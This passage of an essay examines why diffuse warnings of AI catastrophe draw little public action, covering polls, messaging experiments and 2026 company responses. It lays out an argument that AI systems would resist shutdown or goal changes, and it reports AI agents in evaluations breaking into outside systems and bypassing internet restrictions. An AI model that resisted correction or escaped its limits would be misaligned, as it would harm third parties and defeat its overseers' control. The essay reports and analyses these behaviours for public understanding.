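5. **Would anyone bother if nobody else could see it?** If not, its main purpose may be to avoid blame.

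A two-week supply of food and water is a fairly good general precaution. Many disasters interrupt supplies, short interruptions happen often enough for people to know that a stock helps, and it costs little. It is no use against a disaster that kills people immediately, and a family that lives beside a river may need flood insurance more. The Postal Service's nuclear plan was a poor precaution because delivering letters would not have met any need survivors were likely to have.

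People can easily neglect the third question when a distant catastrophe seems more impressive than a familiar one. While researching the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Clarke visited the public library in Valdez, the small town where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends and tankers load. He found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

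## How have people responded to general arguments for AI catastrophe?

The people of Valdez hadn't planned for an oil spill, but they could have named the danger because oil tankers loaded there. The general argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity doesn't identify a danger that specific. In polls, most Americans now say they are concerned that AI could destroy humanity, but very few name AI as one of the issues that matter most to them.

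### The argument in five steps

The version below follows *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the reasoning before assessing some popular objections.

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat.
2. Some things are useful for almost any goal, including staying switched on, gaining resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping the goal unchanged. A capable system will therefore probably pursue them, whatever its makers wanted. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
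3. AI may come to far surpass human intelligence, perhaps quickly if systems can improve themselves and then use their new abilities to improve themselves further.
4. When people notice that a system is doing the wrong thing and try to switch it off or change its goal, it will resist, because either would stop it from achieving that goal.
5. A system much better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses would defeat their attempts to regain control.

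If all five steps are true, humanity could lose control permanently and die out. The third step doesn't have to happen quickly, because a system that took decades to overtake people would eventually be just as hard to control.

Small disagreements about the steps lead to big disagreements about the conclusion. If a reader thinks each of the five steps is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% per step, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Neither figure includes catastrophes that happen in other ways.

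One of those ways is misuse, which Swoboda and colleagues treat separately. For example, a small group might use AI to design a deadly pathogen. This danger is much less diffuse because it has a known cause and path, and a government could respond by checking who orders synthetic DNA.

### Losing to a better chess player

Defenders of the argument often compare it to chess. Someone playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing how. If they could predict the grandmaster's moves, they could play as well as the grandmaster. On this view, people can't foresee how a much more intelligent system would defeat them, and their failure to do so is no evidence that it couldn't.

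Chess ratings show that this kind of prediction can be quite exact. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their past results, the expected score of the stronger player is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should therefore score about 91% of the available points. The formula doesn't contain any moves.

But the chess prediction relies on a record of many earlier games, and nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligent machine. Chess also has fixed rules, equal starting positions and an opponent who is certainly trying to win. A strong player who starts without a queen may lose to a much weaker one, and people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. Defenders can reply that a large enough advantage in skill overcomes a poor starting position, and that people may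 hand over much of that control voluntarily. The analogy shows that someone can reasonably predict a result without knowing how it will come about, but whether people would be in a game like this depends on the five steps.

### Can anyone check the argument or act on it?

Critics reply that an argument without a mechanism can't be checked. If a prediction doesn't specify how or when a catastrophe will happen, no number of years without one counts against it. They add that such an argument gives people little to act on. An engineer can replace a particular valve if she learns that it may fail, but she doesn't know where to start if she learns only that something will go wrong.

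Defenders reply that the separate steps can be checked even though the final path can't. For example, researchers can give a system a task, try to interrupt it and see whether it interferes. Critics also dispute individual steps without needing a path. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", partly because she expected a superintelligent system to care about human values. Defenders add that people can refuse to build such systems, or require evidence of safety first, without knowing how one would escape. They are wary of offering an example path because listeners may think of a way to block it and conclude that they have dealt with the whole danger.

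The defenders are right that people can act without knowing a specific path to catastrophe, although mostly by taking general precautions or acting against the source. They are only partly right about whether the argument can be checked. Experiments on today's systems can test the second and fourth steps, at least for those systems, but only the catastrophe itself could fully test the fifth. Giddens called nuclear war "counterfactual" for the same reason.

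Some critics think that vague talk of the future harmfully distracts people from what AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or making biased decisions. Part of their argument is that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this, and thought it more likely that the success of ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the worries followed.

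Much of the experts' disagreement is also about the missing mechanism. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break guests' statements about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. Opposing guests rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk, they mostly disagreed about what AI would be able to do and what would cause what. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both thought human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expected people to have AI assistants that would block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require complex software that never had a bug.

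Across all the topics, speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with under a tenth of their factual ones, so listeners often have to work out the mechanism themselves. However, these figures come from only one podcast and rely on language models to identify the unstated claims.

### What do people tell pollsters?

The share of Americans who seem worried about extinction depends heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked people to rate the risk. A poll for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked 3,008 registered voters whether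 extinction was likely and which two issues mattered most to them. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words.

| What people said | Poll | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 73% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | 33% |
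| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of their two top issues | The Argument | May–June 2026 | 6% |
| Computers or technology are the country's most important problem | Gallup | July 2026 | Under 0.5% |

People who say they are "concerned" may mean that they expect extinction, or only that it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. This may partly explain why the share falls by more than half when the question is about a high risk, although the polls also had different samples and dates.

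Estimates of the probability vary widely too. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, so no single figure can represent both the large group who think the danger is tiny and the others who think it is high.

Concern may have grown since 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the possibility that AI would end the human race and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% is far higher, but some of the difference may come from the wording, because a system could "threaten human survival" without ending the human race.

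People worry more about AI's other dangers than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% of it eliminating many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. These dangers are easier to picture than extinction, but they also seem more likely, so the polls don't show that people dismiss extinction because it is vague.

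### Concern without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues. So only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, which is roughly 7% of those who expected it (2 ÷ 27). About 4% of voters made AI a priority but didn't think extinction was likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the other 73% (4 ÷ 73). These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make people hardly any more likely to treat it as a top issue.

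These answers are hard to interpret. Some people may have told the pollster that extinction was likely without thinking about it much, as some Americans may have done when they put the odds of a nuclear explosion at fifty-fifty. Others may expect extinction so far in the future that rent and healthcare matter more to them now.

Gallup's question gives an even lower figure, but it is a poor test. Gallup had no separate category for AI, so the nearest was "advancement of computers/technology". The question also asks about the country's problems today, and a similarly worded question missed considerable concern about the climate in 2009. Gallup interviewed people in July, before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's poll.

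Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found the same gap outside the United States. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They report that around 60% of people in various polls, including theirs, were concerned about losing control of AI. But their respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They wrote the paper to work out how to persuade the public to campaign for AI regulation, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in the usual message. However, their finding that AI has low salience agrees with the American polls.

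AI ranks much higher when people rate a list of fears than when they have to think of a problem themselves. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that the 2026 Chapman University survey of American fears included questions about AI for the first time. In April, 52% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, and the fear that AI would harm the economy ranked seventh.

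Before the 2026 midterm elections, US voters were thinking mainly about issues other than AI catastrophe. In October, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest among voters' concerns in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, half of voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of healthcare.

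Most people want action on AI even though the issue has low salience. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

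Independent safety standards are a general precaution, so this evidence suggests that a large majority favours general precautions against a diffuse threat, provided that other people are responsible for taking them.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how hearing the full argument affects people's views, whereas polls record what people think after years of scattered news. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions at the end.

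About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

This makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of those bands. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the participants chose the same band both times. Those who knew least about the subject changed the most:

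| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people. The pattern among the others makes sense, because the arguments would have been new to them but familiar to people who had already heard a great deal.

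The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked about the same statement in 2023. The speaker and the interviewer also ran the study, which had no comparison group. Some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares.

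The general argument apparently can change people's estimates without giving a date or a detailed account of how the catastrophe would happen. By contrast, *The Day After* depicted a nuclear war in detail but didn't change how likely people thought one was. Neither result shows that people will act. Kestin and Soares asked only for opinions, right after the event, so nobody knows whether the audience later donated money, changed careers or forgot about it.

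### What do people do?

Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the danger in 2023. People might have used other search terms or read the news instead, but there was no obvious rush to look up the risk, even though that is one of the easiest things a worried person can do.

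At home, people's responses to AI seem to have more to do with work than with survival. King's College London found that most British parents of 11-to-29-year-olds had not engaged with their children about AI, though about three in ten had discussed what it might mean for their careers. Worry about one's own job is also less common than concern for humanity. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers feared in September 2026 that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. People can tell a pollster they are concerned about human survival without having to do anything about it, whereas those who think their jobs are going may have to retrain or move.

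A small minority of people have responded by campaigning. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, has protested outside Microsoft and OpenAI. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* asks readers to write letters, join protests or donate. Its author describes feeling stressed and anxious while writing it, and says these feelings can either motivate or paralyse people.

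Stockpiling food makes less sense against AI catastrophe than against most threats. It would help if AI caused a long power cut, but not if AI killed everyone. Survivalists who worry about AI also worry about other disasters, so we can learn little from their supplies about how they respond to AI in particular.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a catastrophe is very likely if people build human-level AI soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he nevertheless tells readers to save for retirement, have children and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. Asked about precautions similar to stocking up on canned goods, he suggests keeping plans flexible but otherwise recommends only what people should have done anyway. He has seen people overreact to predictions of disaster and regret it.

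People can follow his advice and still take the danger seriously. Someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe before they retire still has an 80% chance of needing a pension. Even at much higher odds, it would make sense to stop saving only if they had a better use for the money. A researcher therefore can't infer from someone's pension contributions that they reject the argument.

Some people who accept the argument do stop thinking about it. One person had studied it on and off for nine months and found that after a week or two away from the subject, they went back to feeling that everything would be fine. They had to remind themselves how few years might be left. Another worried about not being upset enough, tried to picture the catastrophe to see whether they really believed in it, and felt a calm sadness instead of panic. The first account is close to what Giddens would predict, but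 people who write about their reactions on forums devoted to AI risk are unusual, and two accounts don't show how common either experience is.

### Do Giddens's four reactions fit?

Examples of each of Giddens's ways of living with high-consequence risks are easy to find. The Los Angeles Times quoted Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who mentioned the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". That sounds like pragmatic acceptance, although his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. LeCun's faith in countermeasures is a form of sustained optimism, and PauseAI's protesters are radically engaged. PauseAI also reports that many people first react by laughing, which could be cynical pessimism.

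But people may be laughing because they think the argument is silly, rather than to relieve anxiety, as Giddens's cynics do. Everyone agreed that nuclear weapons existed and could kill millions, but machines that could overpower humanity don't exist yet, and many informed people doubt they ever will. Someone who rejects the argument sees no danger to adapt to, so none of the four reactions describes them.

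Mowshowitz is also hard to classify. He writes publicly about the danger and how people might reduce it, while living an ordinary life. He compared routine with the alternatives before recommending it, so he isn't using it only to keep anxiety out of awareness.

In polls, most Americans want strict rules for AI companies but don't treat AI as a top issue. They are also hard to place in Giddens's list, because they aren't campaigners and can't be very optimistic if they think development is going too fast. The nuclear freeze had many supporters like this too, so this gap in the list isn't unique to AI.

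One difference from the nuclear threat during the Cold War is that people use AI themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society, while 50% said it was good for them personally. At least 7% therefore said both (57 + 50 − 100), and probably many more did.

### Why don't more people act?

Disbelief is part of the explanation. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll did not see a high risk of extinction, and people who put the chance at 1% have less reason to change anything. Political loyalties seem to affect what people believe, since 40% of Democrats saw a high risk, compared with 24% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar division over whether AI's risks are very serious. But disbelief can't explain why a quarter of voters told The Argument's pollsters that extinction was likely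 and still ranked other issues higher.

Trust in the people in charge doesn't explain much either, at least in the United States. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. People might still trust independent scientists to deal with the risk, but those scientists disagree with one another.

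Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about AI catastrophe because it reminds them of death, and that they underestimate how quickly AI could improve. PauseAI also cites denial and the feeling that nothing can be done. Fiske's criticism of the antinuclear psychologists applies to these campaigners too. People may well avoid the subject, but avoidance is as hard to distinguish from disbelief as psychic numbing was from lack of interest.

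Theusch has a simpler explanation: he can't think of anything useful to do. He may be right, since one truck driver's letter to Congress probably won't change how a company trains its models. His explanation matches what Fiske found about nuclear war, and it could explain why even people who expect extinction spend their effort on other things. It hasn't been tested directly in any of these polls. A pollster could ask the 27% who think extinction is likely whether anything they did would help, then check whether those who said yes were more likely to have done something.

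People may also give the claim less weight because it is disputed, which is reasonable if they can't judge the argument themselves. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, while the average was 16%. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from the podcast and found that 82% of the pairs were contradictory. An accountant who hears both sides might settle on a few per cent. That is high enough for her to want safety standards for AI, but she may still vote based on food prices.

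## Does a specific AI threat change the response?

People who put the chance of AI catastrophe at a few per cent might take more notice of a warning about their own jobs, or about a chatbot that harmed somebody's child. Several experiments have compared warnings like these by measuring what people said, usually within minutes of reading something. The responses of AI companies and governments to real incidents in 2026 provide a test with higher stakes, but they are much harder to interpret.

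### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling.

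This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important. Each person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message scored close to zero if people picked it as the best about as often as the worst.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk ranked last. The abstract overstates this last result by calling existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. It was the worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

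The researchers, who work in advocacy and policy, concluded that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. The ranking fits that conclusion, but the themes differ in much more than specificity. Losing a job is more likely than human extinction and would probably happen sooner, and most people have seen it happen to someone. An extinction message that named a company, a system and a year might have done just as badly.

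The closest comparison is between messages about existential risk and messages about weapons of mass destruction, because both concern catastrophes but only the weapons messages involve a familiar way of killing people. The weapons messages did better, but people were already worried about global security, and the test took place just before Netflix released a film about a nuclear missile.

The ranking also can't show that warnings about extinction have no effect, because one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would persuade people to act. Participants also didn't have the chance to sign a real petition.

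People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, which is a problem for anyone hoping to start a campaign. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. These are targeted precautions against a specific threat, as the claim about diffuse threats predicts, but they do nothing about its source.

Internet searches give some evidence of how people respond to real events. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the international summits that followed it. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been using a chatbot. The death of an identified person, with an alleged cause, apparently raised interest in regulation when a general warning from hundreds of experts had not. But a parent who looks up the rules on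 chatbots may not be interested in rules to prevent extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and needn't lead to lasting action.

### Do reminders of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain why existential risk performed poorly partly with terror management theory. According to this theory, culture, relationships and self-esteem protect people from the terror of knowing they will die. When something reminds people of death, they defend these protections. A message that everyone will die should therefore make people defensive and lead them to dismiss it.

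In the standard experiment, some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what they think will happen to them as they die. Others write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a few minutes of distraction, everyone reads an essay, supposedly by an immigrant, that criticises the United States. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will rate the author lower, because the essay attacks a worldview that comforts them.

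An influential meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a moderate effect of this kind, but it has not replicated well. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated a classic experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and could not reproduce the result under any conditions, even where the original researchers had advised on the design. The overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

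Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, reported five more failures. Their first study is the most relevant to AI, because 47 of its 203 participants wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. Their responses didn't differ from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family, so the researchers combined the three groups. On a seven-point scale, the combined group gave the essay's author an average rating of 3.56, compared with 3.55 from the 55 people who had written about their own death. The groups were small, and each participant earned only 35 cents, so some may not have thought very hard about the topic they were given.

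Earlier positive results may also partly reflect selective publication. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but different corrections for publication bias gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

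The part of the theory that says a reminder of death brings death to mind did replicate. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries asked about 3,400 people to write about death or dental pain and then do word puzzles. Those who had written about death were more likely to produce death-related words, for example by completing "COFF_ _" as "coffin" instead of "coffee". The study didn't test whether people then become defensive, which is the part that matters for warnings about AI.

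Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they are inferring the theory's relevance to AI from other subjects. The theory also fits poorly with their own results. News of a teenager's suicide and messages about weapons of mass destruction both remind people of death, yet the news attracted far more searches than the extinction statement, and the messages did better than those on existential risk.

A much larger set of experiments found that people do not simply dismiss warnings of extinction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The participants lived in the United States and Britain (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). Headlines about existential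 threats made people more afraid of them. A strong defensive reaction should have left those fears unchanged or reduced them.

Participants nevertheless remained much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, and reading about extinction didn't reduce that worry. This is evidence against critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. Research from the pandemic likewise found that worrying more about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. But the result may not hold for newspapers or parliaments, which may have room for only one risk, whereas a survey gives people time to consider every risk it lists.

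### One victim or a statistic

People may be willing to spend more to save a particular person than an unknown one, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, pointed out that the effect was widely believed in but that nobody had listed or tested its possible causes, and they discussed four. Small (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, proposed that people choose intuitively and feel more sympathy for an identifiable victim, who therefore receives more than their share of help.

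An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia applied the idea to AI. Participants read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. They reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

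Every story increased concern, and the versions with an individual victim increased it slightly more, by 0.06 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. People found the stories about individuals more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for the difference. The stories didn't seem to work by making the risk feel more controllable, the factor that separated campaigners from everyone else in the Cold War surveys.

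The most compelling story, about someone killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one set in an imagined future. The others were based on news reports. So a danger that hasn't happened yet can concern people if a writer gives it a victim. But this danger also had a known cause and a known path to harm, which the general argument about AI catastrophe lacks.

The wider evidence for the identifiable victim effect has weakened. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists a 2024 replication of Small's donation experiment that found no sign of the effect. Identifiability explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3%. Another replication, with 2,003 Americans, found no difference in people's willingness to help one identified victim and one unidentified victim. The AI experiment measured concern, while these two measured willingness to give,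 so all three results could be right. In that case, a named victim would make people slightly more worried without making them more generous.

A story can have an identifiable victim without an identifiable threat. Both versions of the deepfake story described the same danger, so the experiment varied how vividly people saw the harm but not how specific the threat was. A campaigner could write a moving story about a girl who dies in an AI catastrophe that nobody can explain, and readers might care about the girl but still have no idea what to do.

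### Making a distant risk feel close

People might act on a remote danger if they could see what it would do to their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about themselves in a possible future. The system first asks about the person's circumstances. An AI then writes a plausible opening, predicts how that future would affect the person and sketches a plot. The person continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the AI suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

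Two experiments tested the system on risks that did not come from AI. In the first, with 1,007 people, one group used the system to write about needing a specialist and facing a 14-month wait because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 people, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read a story by experts on the same general topic, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

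Everyone then rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and answered questions about policy. The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

| | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
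| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Writing the story, rather than reading the experts' story, made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it raised support for policy much more for satellites. If responses follow a bell curve, about 64% of those who wrote about the medical delay felt closer to the issue than the average reader did, as did about 65% of those who wrote about satellites. About 56% of the medical delay writers supported policy more than the average reader did, compared with about 71% of the satellite writers.

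Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because most people already had settled views on science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better. In the first experiment, policy support rose by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about science funding and hardly at all among the rest. Similarly, the people in the Harvard audience who had heard least about AI catastrophe changed their estimates the most.

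The questions may also explain some of the gap. One of the two policy questions on science funding was how much American science had benefited the person over the past ten years, and a story about a future doctor's appointment gives people little reason to change their answer. The satellite experiment used seven questions, including whether people would vote against a politician who cut cybersecurity funding.

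Details helped some people believe the story and gave others something to reject. The 14-month wait was among the things participants most often praised and most often criticised. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 usable criticisms were that the events were implausible, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A detailed story of an AI catastrophe would have the same problem, since some listeners might reject the whole danger because one detail seemed wrong. This gives defenders of the general argument another reason not to offer an example path.

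Other participants became so interested in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Something similar happened in the focus groups on jobs, where people who felt personally threatened thought about what they would do for themselves.

The satellite experiment comes closer than the others to holding the danger constant, because the experts' story also described a satellite attack. But it varied how personal the danger felt, and both groups read or wrote about a specific threat. Nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment on AI catastrophe that varies only whether the path to disaster is named. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted. They warn that someone could use such a system to make an invented risk feel close, so the fact that a danger feels close is not evidence that it is real.

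### Before and after July 2026

In July 2026, the public learned that AI agents being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems. People had warned for years that AI systems might escape human control. Now they could point to specific systems and victims, and to a record of how the break-ins happened.

Two earlier actions show how the industry had responded to the general danger. Many executives signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it committed nobody to a particular measure. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

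After the incidents, both companies stopped some of their work. Anthropic announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

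In September, the proposals broadened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

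| Action | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction | May 2023 | Call for action, with no measure attached |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | February 2026 | Removal of a general precaution |
| Anthropic halts certain evaluations and training | August 2026 | Mostly targeted |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training | August 2026 | Partly targeted |
| Amodei's proposals | September 2026 | General |
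| White House accord | September 2026 | General |

Anthropic's halt to evaluations is the clearest targeted precaution, because its models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly. OpenAI's pause in training is harder to classify because it could reduce several dangers, although its agents had also carried out their attack during an evaluation.

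The most useful comparison is between two decisions by Anthropic. In February, facing a danger it could describe only in general terms, the company withdrew a promise to stop developing new models. Six months later, after its own models caused trouble that it could describe specifically, it paused some of its work. This fits the claim that specific threats lead to targeted action. But pausing a few activities for several weeks costs far less than halting development, so the lower cost may explain why the company acted.

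### Why did the companies act?

The incidents made the danger more specific, but they also gave the companies other reasons to act.

One reason is blame, and Power's distinction between primary and secondary risk applies here. When experts say that AI might someday escape control, no single company has to answer for it. Once a company's own agents have broken into someone's systems, the company needs to show customers, investors and officials that it is doing something. Announcing a pause shows this, whether or not the pause makes anyone safer.

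A break-in also has legal consequences that a possible catastrophe doesn't. The organisation that was attacked can sue or complain to the authorities, and if the company let its agents continue, a court might treat a second attack more harshly than the first. A sensible lawyer would advise stopping the work even if she didn't believe AI could cause extinction.

Competitive pressure also changed. Anthropic's February policy reflected a worry about falling behind, which is weaker when a rival stops at the same time. In August both companies had something to fix, so each lost less ground by pausing. The accord sets the same terms for six companies, so each should lose less ground by complying, although a voluntary accord can't prevent one of them from breaking its commitments.

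The incidents probably also changed how likely people thought a disaster was. A manager who had thought that agents might break out of a test now knew that they had. Like the Denver resident who hears that terrorists have chosen his city, the manager could reasonably do more because the danger now seemed more likely, even if the threat's being specific had no effect of its own.

Finally, the incidents gave engineers something they could fix immediately, and the 2023 statement did not. Engineers who know that a badly configured evaluation let a system out can switch off that evaluation.

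The responses of companies that had no such incident would help separate these explanations, because those companies learned about the same specific danger but faced much less blame and legal exposure. If they stopped similar tests to check their own arrangements, the specific information probably mattered in itself. If they carried on, blame and legal exposure would look more important, although the companies might also have had good reason to think their tests were safer.

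Some of what happened doesn't fit the claim. Amodei's proposals and the accord are general precautions, but they came after the danger had become specific. Perhaps a particular failure persuaded people, reasonably, that there were others they hadn't found. If so, a specific threat can lead to general precautions as well as targeted ones. Anthropic's decision in February doesn't fit either, because it removed a general precaution under a diffuse threat instead of keeping the existing policy or adding to it.

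### Fixing one failure and missing the next

A response to one incident may prevent only a repeat of it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in another run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause on all other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents earlier in the summer, so the trigger is uncertain. Either way, OpenAI's later response covered far more activities than its first, which suggests that it no longer thought a narrow measure was enough.

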